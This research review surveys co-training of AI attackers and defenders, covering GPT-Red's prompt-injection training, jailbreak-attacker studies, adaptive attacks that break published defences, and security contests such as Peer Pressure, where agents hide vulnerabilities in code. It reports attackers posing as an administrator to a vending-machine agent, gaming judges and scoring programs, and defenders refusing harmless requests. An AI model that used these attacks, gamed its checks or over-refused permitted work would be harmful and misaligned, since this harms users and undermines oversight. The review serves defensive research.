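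### What a prompt injection is

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. When an assistant summarises someone's email, it reads the owner's request and whatever strangers have written in the messages. An attacker can therefore put instructions in a message to try to make the assistant, for example, send out private data or delete files. This is called an indirect prompt injection. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the attack into the conversation to override the developer's rules. In a jailbreak, a related attack, the user tries to get content that the model's maker forbids.

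Developers try to prevent injections by teaching the model an order of priority. The system's rules come first, then the application developer's, then the user's requests. Text that arrives through a tool, such as a web page, comes last.

### How GPT-Red trained

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained the attacker with roughly as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. Training repeats seven steps.

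1. The program picks a task, such as a web search, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It picks the place where the attacker may insert something, usually the output of one tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking a password.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, sees how it responds and submits a final version. The trial attempts don't count.
4. Validity checks, some by ordinary programs and some by language models, test whether the attack keeps to the stated conditions. An invalid attack earns 0.
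5. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
6. The attacker earns reward for reaching its goal. The defender earns reward for resisting and for finishing its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The conditions are meant to match what a real attacker could do. GPT-Red may change a single tool response or a few unimportant files, but not the tool itself or the user's privileged files. In a separate experiment, an attacker that revised one attack using the defender's replies succeeded much more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

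It isn't clear how much the attacker and defenders adapted to each other in the main training run. The paper describes the defenders as learning at the same time as GPT-Red, but it also describes them as a suite of OpenAI's past models. The most detailed evidence about how the two sides adapt comes from smaller, controlled experiments, in which an attacker without the usual safety training faced a smaller GPT-5 series model.

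### How to tell that attacks are getting stronger

Early in training, attackers wrote crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later, some attacks imitated the defender's own reasoning, and the defender treated the attacker's text as a conclusion it had already reached. Wallace and colleagues base this account on reading examples. They don't report how common each kind of attack was at different stages, so it's unclear how far the later, more complex attacks replaced the simple ones.

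The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack achieves its goal. In the controlled experiments, it dipped whenever the defender learned to resist the current strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Two sides cycling through the same strategies could produce this pattern without improving, so the researchers tested attackers from different stages of training against earlier and later defenders, as Cliff and Miller tested their simulated creatures against ancestors. Later attackers did better against nearly all versions of the defender. This is good evidence of real progress, although it covers one kind of task and only defenders from the same training run.

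A falling success rate is also ambiguous, because the attacks may have become weaker or the defence better. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the two in an arena that can pair any attacker with any defence. When the defence blocks an attack, the arena still lets the target model respond, scores the response and then discards it. This score helps distinguish a strong attack that the defence barely caught from a weak one.

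The arena also records whether the defence was what stopped an attack. In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal defence had a perfect success rate without blocking anything, because the target model refused all 30 attacks on its own.

In two smaller studies, the contest between attacker and defender eventually settled, which does not support the idea that attacks keep getting stronger indefinitely. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trained the attacker and defender as separate models that took turns to learn. The researchers then tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests. The attackers improved early on, then the defenders adapted, and after that the attackers found it increasingly hard to discover better attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also trained two separate models,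 whose rewards fluctuated for about 500 steps and then levelled off. The attackers in these studies may have reached the limits of small models, so a larger one might have improved further.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

An attacker can become stronger while relying on fewer kinds of attack. In preliminary GPT-Red runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks that worked. Adding defenders that resisted different kinds of attack gave the attacker a reason to look for each one's particular weakness. In one demonstration with nine defenders, attacks that had beaten one defender did not always work on the others. All nine were frozen, so the variety here came from the mix of defenders and didn't require any of them to adapt.

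Training against an opponent that adapts can also make attacks more varied. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. They had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

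But Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker narrowed to a few ways of framing its requests even though its defender was learning. They tried two methods that keep a model's wording varied, but neither solved the problem. An attacker can vary its wording widely without changing its strategy. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies directly, or training against a pool of different defenders, as GPT-Red did.

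### Why the attacker needs a head start

Bullwinkel and colleagues used a learning method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each harmful request, the attacker makes several attempts, and the method compares every attempt with the group. If r is an attempt's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − μ)/σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

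Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, they all equal the average, and the attacker learns nothing from them. (The actual scores fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which helps a little.)

When both models started from scratch, the defender dominated, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a good one. The researchers therefore trained the attacker alone against a fixed GPT-4.1 before training the attacker and defender in alternation. For comparison, they also trained defenders against attackers that had no head start, and tested both groups of defenders on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. On average, 32.1% of the requests succeeded against defenders whose attackers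 had no head start, and 21.8% succeeded against defenders whose attackers had one. The researchers ran each version only three times, and the results without a head start varied so widely that chance could explain the difference.

In MAGIC, an ordinary model mostly refused to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first had it imitate examples of 20 ways to disguise a request. During the contest, the attacker began to combine disguises it had learned separately, such as role-play and translation.

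An attacker needs skill as well as willingness, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a version of the model Qwen2.5-14B with its safety training removed. With a single message, it got GPT-4.1 to comply with 22.5% of a set of harmful requests. The same model trained as an attacker succeeded with 79.1%, so most of what training added was skill.

### A defender that refuses everything

If all the training requests were harmful, refusing every request would be a perfect strategy for the defender and would produce a useless model. Liu and colleagues found that LLM-LAT, a rival defence method, nearly eliminated harmful answers from one Llama model, but the model then complied with only 0.4% of the harmless requests in a test called XSTest, down from 92.4%.

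The usual way to keep the defender from refusing everything is to mix in harmless requests. Suppose the defender earns +1 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. If every request is harmful, refusing everything earns an average of 1. If half are harmless, refusing everything earns an average of 0, while a defender that refuses only the harmful ones still earns 1.

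Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both use an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests, and the attacker rewrites the harmless ones to look suspicious. The attacker also gains when the defender wrongly refuses a harmless request, so it has a reason to exploit excessive caution as well as carelessness. GPT-Red's defenders also have a reason to avoid excessive caution, because they must finish the user's task to earn their full reward.

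Wen and colleagues tested what the contest contributes by training three defenders from the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the first on plain harmful requests with no attacker, the second against an attacker that had learned to write attacks but was no longer updated, and the third against an attacker that kept learning.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeed | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
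|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Learning attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The defender that trained without an attacker refused half of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, so it seems to have learned to refuse whatever looks like an attack. Training against a learning attacker didn't produce the lowest attack success rate on this test, but it did produce a defender that resisted most attacks and still answered nearly all harmless requests.

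Liu and colleagues found a clearer gain in safety. With a larger model, 37.2% of disguised harmful requests succeeded after self-play, compared with 50.5% after training on a fixed set of attacks. The two defenders answered almost the same share of harmless requests. But the fixed set came from an existing collection, not a trained attacker, so the self-play attacks may have helped because they were better, whether or not they adapted to the defender. The same doubt applies to Wallace and colleagues' finding that defenders became more robust when trained against self-play attackers than against frozen ones, because the frozen attackers had never trained for the task.

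Bullwinkel and colleagues compared several methods on the same starting model, again Qwen2.5-7B. AdvGame is an earlier method that also trains separate attackers and defenders. The middle three columns give attack success rates on three collections of harmful requests.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
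| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| GRPO, smaller attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| GRPO, larger attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

The larger attacker produced the more robust defender. Both GRPO defenders remained fairly weak against DAN, a set of older jailbreaks with a distinctive style, perhaps because they trained against a narrow range of attacks. The ranking of methods is less certain because the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame figures come from AdvGame's developers. In Liu and colleagues' own tests of Self-RedTeam, this model answered 96.0% of the harmless XSTest requests.

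### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6 to train on, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's training. Models since GPT-5.2 had likewise trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. OpenAI's attackers and its products therefore adapt to each other slowly, one generation at a time.

Several of the tests reuse material from a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents through indirect injections (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

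| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red writes new attacks for the competition's scenarios | under 4% succeed |
| Human attacks from the competition, replayed | none succeeds, after correction of one scoring error |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | resists 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | resists between just over 50% and 89% |

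The last row reports the most demanding test. For part of it, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back from training whole datasets and all agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs by itself.

They point out that errors and ambiguities in the scoring sometimes prevent any model from reaching 100%. They also say the exercise with the 4% result exaggerates the danger, because a real product has further layers of protection around the model. However, the 4% is an average over attempts, and attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker with 50 attempts would have an 87% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts at the same target tend to fail together, so the true figure is probably lower,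 but it could still be far above 4%.

GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the competition's scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target, compared with 13% for human participants, according to IT Brief UK's account of OpenAI's announcement. After practising in a simulation, it also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as an administrator and achieved all three of its assigned goals, including cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents. Wallace and colleagues say people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

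But GPT-Red is the attacker whose methods GPT-5.6 learned to resist. KataGo similarly learned to handle the original ring attack, then lost to a newly trained adversary. The closest equivalent would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, which Wallace and colleagues don't report doing.

The figures are OpenAI's own, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that independent testing is still needed. The public competition was a more independent test, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped design it. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and that every model failed against some of them. The competition took place before GPT-5.6 existed.

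An informal challenge was more encouraging. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from his AI assistant by email, and that all 6,000 attempts failed. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so the result isn't evidence about GPT-Red's contribution, but it suggests that a model can resist casual attackers without OpenAI's method.

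### Does co-training stop attackers who adapt?

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show that testing a defence against familiar attacks can be badly misleading. They examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They then tailored attacks to each defence, using reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 participants. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

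One of the 12, MetaSecAlign, trains a model on examples of injections. Attacks against it succeeded 2% of the time when drawn from a fixed set and 96% of the time once the attacker could adapt. PIGuard, a separate filter that looks for suspicious text, was among the more resistant, but 71% of attacks still got past it.

Nasr and colleagues argue from earlier work on image recognition that training on a fixed set of attacks fails. The only training that has given meaningful robustness searches for new attacks as the defender learns, and it protects only against the kinds of attack in the search. Co-training also searches this way, so it is a reasonable response to their criticism. (Milad Nasr is also one of GPT-Red's developers.) But it isn't guaranteed to work. Data Sentinel, another of the 12, is a detector tuned against an opponent that was trying to evade it, and Nasr and colleagues' attack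 still bypassed it in every case.

Two of the co-training studies prove that the defender is safe at equilibrium, where it can't do better by changing its strategy. The defender can always refuse, which earns at least 0, so its equilibrium reward against any attack must also be at least 0, which is how the researchers define "safe". Liu and colleagues' guarantee applies to the defender's average reward, so it would allow an occasional harmful answer if the others made up for it. Wen and colleagues use a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender responds as well as possible to every prompt it could receive, so every answer it might give is safe.

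Both guarantees assume that training reaches the equilibrium and that the judge that assigns rewards is always right. Neither assumption holds in practice. Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges are language models or classifiers, which attackers can fool.

Adaptive attackers still succeeded on most requests after the defenders were trained in these tests. On one fixed test, MAGIC reduced the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 36.5% to 2.3%. Wen and colleagues then tested the model with X-Teaming, in which a language model plans several approaches to the same harmful request and adjusts them over a conversation. At least one of ten approaches worked for 94.9% of requests before training and for 85.4% afterwards. Self-RedTeam also reduced X-Teaming's success rate only modestly, from 88% to 80% with the same model and from 76% to 66% with a larger one.

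These defenders are small, and they trained mostly or entirely on single messages. GPT-5.6 had far more varied training and may resist attacks better. But results from the small models show that co-training can bring attack success close to zero on a fixed test while a determined attacker still usually succeeds.

### Which features of aggression appeared?

These attackers change mostly by becoming more skilled, because training rewards attacks that work and that the defender fails to recognise. Misleading the defender is part of the exercise, like bluffing in poker. An attacker would breach norms only if it misled somebody outside the contest, such as the researchers, and none of these studies measured that.

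These results also provide little evidence of high-risk attacks. GPT-Red can test as many drafts as its allowance permits, and only the last one counts, so it rarely has to take a risk. A real attacker's failed attempt might alert the victim. The training leaves out this deterrent, much like a Hawk–Dove game in which fights cause no injuries.

It is harder to tell whether attackers learn to do more harm than winning requires, because the designers partly built that harm into the goal. GPT-Red's reward for jailbreaks rises as the defender's answer gets closer to the most harmful one possible, so an attacker that pushes for a worse answer after getting a bad one earns more reward. In the vending-machine exercise, cancelling another customer's order was one of the three assigned goals.

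Exploitation of flaws is the only feature that clearly appeared. Some attackers in OpenAI's experiments found requests that exposed ambiguities in the defender's instructions or in the program that scored the answers, so a reasonable reply counted as a failure. Others could have scored by supplying the forbidden content themselves and asking only for a translation, so Wallace and colleagues added a filter to reject such attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers sometimes answered the harmful request instead of writing an attack, so the researchers gave those prompts a score of zero. They also had to guard against the defender confusing the judge by replying in another language.

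An attacker doesn't seem to need an arms race to learn to break the rules of its task. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed defender kept a high success rate partly by changing the meaning of the requests it was supposed to disguise. Since the defender never adapted, the cause was probably a reward that favored successful attacks but did too little to make the attacker preserve the requests' meaning.

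## Does the arms race carry over to software and network security?

When attackers and defenders of software both learn, each can push the other to improve, but few experiments have let both sides learn. In most tests on networks, one side follows a script or does not learn during the test. One reason is time, since an AI agent can take many hours to attack a realistic network, while a program can finish a game of Go against itself in minutes. It therefore makes sense to start with a very artificial setting, where researchers could run many rounds of competition, and work towards real systems.

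### Programs that fight in Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which small programs compete inside a simulated computer. The computer's memory is a loop of typically 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and the programs take turns executing instructions. Any program can overwrite any cell, including the cells that hold its opponent's code. A program usually stops because it executes an instruction that its opponent planted, and the last program still running wins. Some programs scatter these instructions through memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for the opponent before attacking.

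In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues evolved such programs with the small language model GPT-4.1 mini. The model writes programs and proposes changes to them, and a simulator tests each new version in battle. The first round is a search for a program that beats one starting program. Each later round is a search for one that beats the earlier champions, which no longer change.

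A battle between N programs distributes N points evenly over its length, and the programs still alive at each moment share the points equally. In a two-program battle, each program scores 1 if both survive to the end. If one dies halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the other scores 1.5. A program can gain by surviving longer and by killing its rivals sooner.

The researchers first ran a single round against each of 294 programs written by people. For 283 of them, at least one evolved program could win or tie. But each evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of the 294 on average, so most were specialized for one opponent.

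They then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting programs. As the rounds went on, the champions beat or tied a growing share of 317 human designs that they had not trained against. One champion beat 80% of the human designs. Champions from separate runs also increasingly did well and badly against the same opponents, although their code stayed as varied as before. This looks like convergence on a robust general strategy, much as AlphaZero settled on standard chess openings. The convergence was weak, though, and was visible only when the researchers pooled many runs.

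Requiring each new program to beat up to ten earlier champions, instead of only the latest, also reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors loops by 77%. But the programs became more general even when they faced only the latest champion. Each round started its search from the earlier champions, so some of the improvement may come from searching for longer. Running an equally long search against one fixed opponent would show how much the changing opponents contributed.

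Kumar and colleagues didn't directly measure whether the programs became more destructive. Their closest measure was the number of different memory cells a program used. A program that scattered destructive instructions everywhere would use many cells, but the most successful programs used few cells and ran many threads, which are separate streams of instructions. An opponent has to stop every thread to kill such a program. Covering more memory helped only programs with few threads. The best programs therefore seem to have won by being hard to kill rather than by overwriting as much memory as possible. However, these figures average early and late rounds together, so they can't show whether destruction grew. Killing is also the point of the game, so evidence of harm beyond what winning needs would have to be something like a program that keeps overwriting memory after its last rival has died.

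### Simulated networks

The most widely used test for trained network defenders is CAGE Challenge 4, a simulation of an organisation's computer network. A team of defending agents tries to contain an intruder while simulated users work. The team loses points when users can't work or reach services, and when the intruder disrupts a machine, so scores are negative and closer to zero is better.

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), Rice, Park and Kwasinski ran the two leading defenders with published code against the challenge's standard scripted attacker and against "Wrecker", an intruder they wrote by hand.

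| Defender | Average score against the standard attacker | Average score against Wrecker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −1,115.65 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −842.76 |

Wrecker can take the same actions as the standard attacker but chooses them with different probabilities. It takes full control of machines faster and tends to return to those it already controls. While part of the network remains unexplored, the standard attacker uses half of its moves on a machine it fully controls to look for other machines, whereas Wrecker uses 5% of those moves to search and the rest for disruption.

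Wrecker is more aggressive because it was designed that way, not because of competition. The sixfold loss also doesn't prove the defenders had a blind spot, because an attacker that spends more time on disruption would hurt almost any defender more. Training a defender against Wrecker would show how much of the damage was avoidable.

Small score differences in this benchmark mean little. The simulator deducts a point whenever a defender orders the restoration of a machine, even if the order has no effect because the defender is still busy. This penalty is missing from the tables that explain the scoring, yet it accounts for 41% of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker and about 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders. The same defender's average over the same 100 simulated attacks could also vary by up to 14.9 points by chance, while only 4.65 points separated the top two entries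 in the official ranking.

Other researchers have trained the attacker and kept the defender fixed. In *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026), Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues compared two kinds of attacker, those trained by reinforcement learning and language models with no training for the task. They counted an attack as successful if it disrupted at least one machine.

| Network | Best trained attacker | Best language model |
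|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4 | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 machines | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines | 0.0% | 55.0% |

On the largest network, the trained attackers always broke into a first machine but almost never gained administrator rights on it. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent can therefore produce a strong attacker in one simulated network and an ineffective one in another.

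In CAGE 4, the attacker's reward was the defender's loss with the sign reversed. An attacker that had disrupted one machine earned more by disrupting a second, so harm was the goal and no amount of it was excessive. The researchers could measure excess harm by rewarding a limited objective, such as reaching one particular file, and counting the damage done on the way.

In *The MAL Simulator* (2026), Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues trained an attacker and defenders in separate experiments, then matched them against each other. The defenders did much worse against the trained attacker than they had before, which supports the researchers' view that defenders need testing against attackers that learn. But the trained attacker also reached its targets more efficiently than attackers that followed fixed search rules, so the defenders may have done worse because it was stronger overall, whether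 or not it exploited weaknesses specific to them. Neither side was then trained against the other, so the experiment did not test for an arms race.

In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026), Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik added new policies for both attackers and defenders, using policy-space response oracles, a method that trains each new policy against a mixture of the opponents found so far. Scoring the pairings takes the most computation. With 20 attackers and 20 defenders, 400 pairings each need many simulator runs, and adding one policy to each side creates 41 more. The researchers therefore simulated only the pairings most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicted the others. On two cyber-defence simulators, this produced less exploitable strategies than rival methods when few simulations were allowed. This result doesn't show whether the attacks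 became harsher, because exploitability measures only how well strategies hold up against opponents.

### Co-training on real code

The best test of an arms race in software security is *Peer Pressure* (2026), in which Pahwa, Ge and colleagues at Amazon trained four attackers and four defenders together on the code of real applications. Each attacker and defender is a small set of adjustable numbers added to the same frozen language model, so keeping several of each takes few extra computing resources.

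The attacker receives a programming task, such as adding a feature, along with a place in the code and a known type of weakness. It must complete the task while hiding a weakness of that type in its change. In 30% of cases, it must instead make a similar change without a weakness. A defender then reviews the change and decides whether it is safe. Because the attacker writes both kinds of change, the defender can't succeed just by recognising the attacker's style.

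#### How the reward works

Before anyone scores the review, a program applies the change in an isolated container, builds the application, runs its tests and tries to exploit the weakness. This is the validity check. The attacker's reward is

R = F(1 − q),

where F is 1 if the change passes every check and 0 otherwise, and q is the defenders' average confidence in the correct answer. If the four defenders give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, then q = 0.5 and a valid change earns 0.5. A change that fools all four defenders but breaks the application earns nothing. In a second version of the experiment, the defender searches the whole codebase and must also say where the weakness is, and the attacker gains if it points to the wrong place.

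When a change is safe, the attacker earns reward if defenders raise a false alarm, much as the attackers in Self-RedTeam and MAGIC gain from wrongful refusals. The defender is trained to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on vulnerable and safe changes. A defender that flags every change catches all the vulnerable ones but misjudges all the safe ones, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

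The learning method compares each agent with a peer that faced the same task and opponents, so that an agent doesn't get credit for being assigned an easy task. If two attackers earn 0.9 and 0.7 on an easy task, the first gets credit for being 0.2 better, the same as if they had earned 0.4 and 0.2 on a hard one. Pahwa and colleagues found that this comparison improved the defender's balanced accuracy on unfamiliar applications by 2.3 percentage points.

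#### Why one pair gets stuck

With only one attacker and one defender, the pair settled on a single strategy and stopped learning. The attacker probably keeps using the disguise that works best until the defender recognises it. After that, nearly every attempt fails and neither side has a learning signal. The defender's reward keeps rising when this happens, so the failure can look like progress.

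A group is less likely to get stuck because when one member's disguises fail, the others' may still work. To keep the group varied, the researchers removed its weakest member every 50 rounds. They ranked members by their results against opponents, plus a bonus for concealment methods that differed from those of their nearest peer. The replacement was either a randomly altered copy of a strong member or a blend of two. This resembles population-based training in the narrow sense, except that it alters the networks instead of the training settings. Without the removals and the bonus, balanced accuracy on unfamiliar applications fell by 1.2 points and the attackers used fewer concealment methods.

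#### What both sides learned

The rate at which attackers evaded detection with working weaknesses rose from 0.19 to 0.37 against the defenders from the start of training. The defenders' balanced accuracy rose from 62% to 89% against the initial attackers. Against the current defenders, the attackers' evasion rate showed no clear trend and averaged 0.14. Both sides were improving at about the same pace, so the improvement didn't show in their matches against each other. This is good evidence for the first step of the claim, that competition creates an arms race.

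The researchers then tested the defender on four applications that neither side had seen.

| How the defender trained | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No security training | 55.9% |
| Labelled security examples only | 59.3% |
| Against an attacker that didn't adapt | 60.8% |
| One attacker and one defender, both learning | 61.4% |
| Four defenders, no co-training | 62.2% |
| Four attackers and four defenders, both learning | 64.8% |

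Training against attackers that adapted therefore added 4 points compared with training against one that didn't. The defender trained against a frozen attacker still did 1.5 points better than it did with labelled examples alone, so Pahwa and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the gain from competition vanishes when the opponent is frozen. The full benefit seems to need both variety and adaptation, because training a single attacker and defender together did barely better than training against the frozen attacker and slightly worse than using four defenders without co-training, though differences this small could be chance. If the frozen attacker was an early, weak version, some of the 4 points may also reflect the adapting attackers' strength rather than their adaptation.

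A score of 64.8% is still modest, since guessing would score 50%. On new changes to the application it had trained on, the defender scored 87.0%, so much of what it learned didn't carry over. False alarms would also be a serious problem in practice. Even on the familiar application, a setting that catches 84% of vulnerable changes wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If one change in a hundred is vulnerable, a thousand changes would produce about 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

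In the version that searches whole codebases, the defender had to find weaknesses described in 172 security advisories held out of training. It found 23, compared with 10 when trained on labelled examples instead and 7 with no training. Of the 31 hardest, it found only one, while a larger model without this training found four.

The same method worked for jailbreaks, with the attacker rewriting harmful requests and the defender acting as a filter. The filter cut the attack success rate from 36.0% to 4.6% and wrongly blocked few harmless requests. The rate was 8.9% with WildGuard, an existing filter, and 8.2% with a filter from a single learning pair. These figures come from a fixed test, so, as with MAGIC, they may overstate how well the filter resists adaptive attackers. In a harder test, the trained attacker raised its success rate against WildGuard from 12.4% to 27.8%, and 9.3% of those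 attacks got past the new filter. But the new filter had trained against that attacker, so an attacker it hadn't seen might do better.

None of this shows growing aggression. The researchers chose the type of weakness and where it went, so an attacker, whose assigned task was deception, could get better at hiding a weakness but couldn't choose a more damaging one. The validity check also removed the reward for submitting suspicious-looking code that can't be exploited, which would be the most obvious way to game the rules.

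*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI attackers against AI reviewers, but the models didn't learn from one match to the next. Six attackers hid exploitable weaknesses in maintenance work on 14 widely used software libraries, and three reviewers each caught between 85% and 91% of the 1,088 valid attacks. When attackers could spread a weakness over a long series of real changes, about one in six attempts still left a working exploit after review. The researchers suggest using the results to train attackers and reviewers against each other.

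### When the target fights back

AI agents can also compete on live systems without any training between matches. In CyberArena, two agents each run a service with security weaknesses. Each agent tries to break into the other's service and can repair its own code during the match. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, describes 466 matches among 12 AI systems. Each match has three 20-minute rounds, and repairs carry over from one round to the next. In each round, an agent tries to capture a "flag", secret data that proves it got in.

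Three of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3, had each solved the same 30 tasks when working alone against targets that didn't respond. In matches on those tasks, their third-round capture rates were 52%, 37% and 35%, respectively.

Much of this drop probably comes from defenders repairing their code. GPT-5.6 Sol typically installed its first repair after 2.3 minutes, while the other systems typically took between 3.9 and 12.3 minutes. In one match against GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 found the same weakness as its opponent, along with two variants of it. But it installed the three repairs together after 18.9 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken its flag in the first minute.

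The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of an opponent. The researchers chose the 30 tasks because all three models had solved them, so even a second attempt without an opponent might not have reached 100%. An agent in a match also has to spend time on its own defence. The lower capture rates show how an active opponent affects an attacker, but they don't show what self-play would teach it, because nobody updated the models between matches.

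Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran another test with no active opponent, on a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Automated protection was running on the machines, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no person or AI agent responded to the intrusion.

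The result is strong evidence of growing skill, but it doesn't show whether competition produced that skill, because the test compares finished models and not ways of training them. The research organisation RAND argues in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that such tests should include active defenders, although this makes them considerably more complex and expensive.

### How security differs from a board game

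Self-play worked so well in Go partly because games can be played quickly. The smaller version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days. In the AISI test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 4.9 million runs would cost about $820 million and take more than 8,000 years if they ran one after another. Simplified simulators cut the cost by leaving out details that a real attack might depend on. Rice and colleagues know of no real network that uses a defender trained by reinforcement learning.

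The two players in Go also have almost identical roles, so one network can play both sides. In network security, a defender has to protect every way in because an attacker needs only one. The two sides have different actions and may value the same result differently, so Lanier and colleagues treat these contests as general-sum games. Researchers usually need two separate learners, which may not stay evenly matched. CyberArena restores some symmetry by giving every agent both roles.

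Unlike the rules of Go, which are complete before the first move, what is possible in security depends on the software, and even its owners may not know everything it allows. For example, a configuration error in AISI's network let the models reach protected machines more easily than the designers had intended. Exploiting flaws in the rules, one of the four features of aggression, is therefore harder to identify in security, because an attacker is supposed to find flaws in the target. An attack on the scoring program or on systems outside the exercise would count as exploiting flaws in the rules.

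Attackers have more freedom to invent new moves in some experiments than in others. In CAGE 4, the attacker chooses from a fixed list of actions. In Pahwa and colleagues' experiment, it can find new ways to hide a weakness but can't introduce a new type of weakness. The models in AISI's test had far more freedom, and they built their own tools and worked out new techniques. So far, the experiments in which both sides learn have given attackers little room to escalate, and AISI's test, which gave them the most, involved no training.

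#### Checking who won

Counting a finished Go board settles who won. In security, a working exploit proves that a weakness exists, but the software may still be unsafe if an exploit fails. Running the code is still a much better way to check for weaknesses than reading it. When Pahwa and colleagues compared the two methods, judgements from reading alone wrongly flagged 18.3% of the changes that no exploit could trigger.

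Attackers may also try to fake a win. In CyberDual, an attacker writes part of the program under test, so it could make the program print a false crash report. The scoring program therefore also relies on signals from the operating system, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge one kind of forgery that it can't rule out.

The easiest way for a defender to cheat is to switch off the service, because nobody can break into a program that isn't running. Availability checks prevent this by testing whether the service still does its job. CyberArena runs these checks from a separate container, testing both whether each service responds and whether its particular functions work. According to 机器之心, a match score has three equal parts: capturing the opponent's flags, protecting one's own, and keeping the service working. An agent that keeps its service running but loses its own flag in half the rounds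 earns half of the protection points and all of the availability points, or 50% of the total. If it shuts the service down, it earns at most the protection points, or 33%.

Repairs can also disrupt a service without taking it offline, so a good score has to weigh protection against disruption. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports a test of several defenders on a realistic network, with about 30 runs for each. The defender that best limited damage from attacks also had the highest defence cost. A version trained with noise got the best overall score, largely because its defence cost was lower.

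A code reviewer could cheat in a similar way by rejecting everything. CyberDual gives no credit to a reviewer that undoes the attacker's whole change, since that would also remove the legitimate work. But its scoring doesn't check whether repaired code still works as intended. A reviewer trained on this reward could therefore learn to remove any feature that looks risky, so the researchers would need to add that check before using the reward for co-training.

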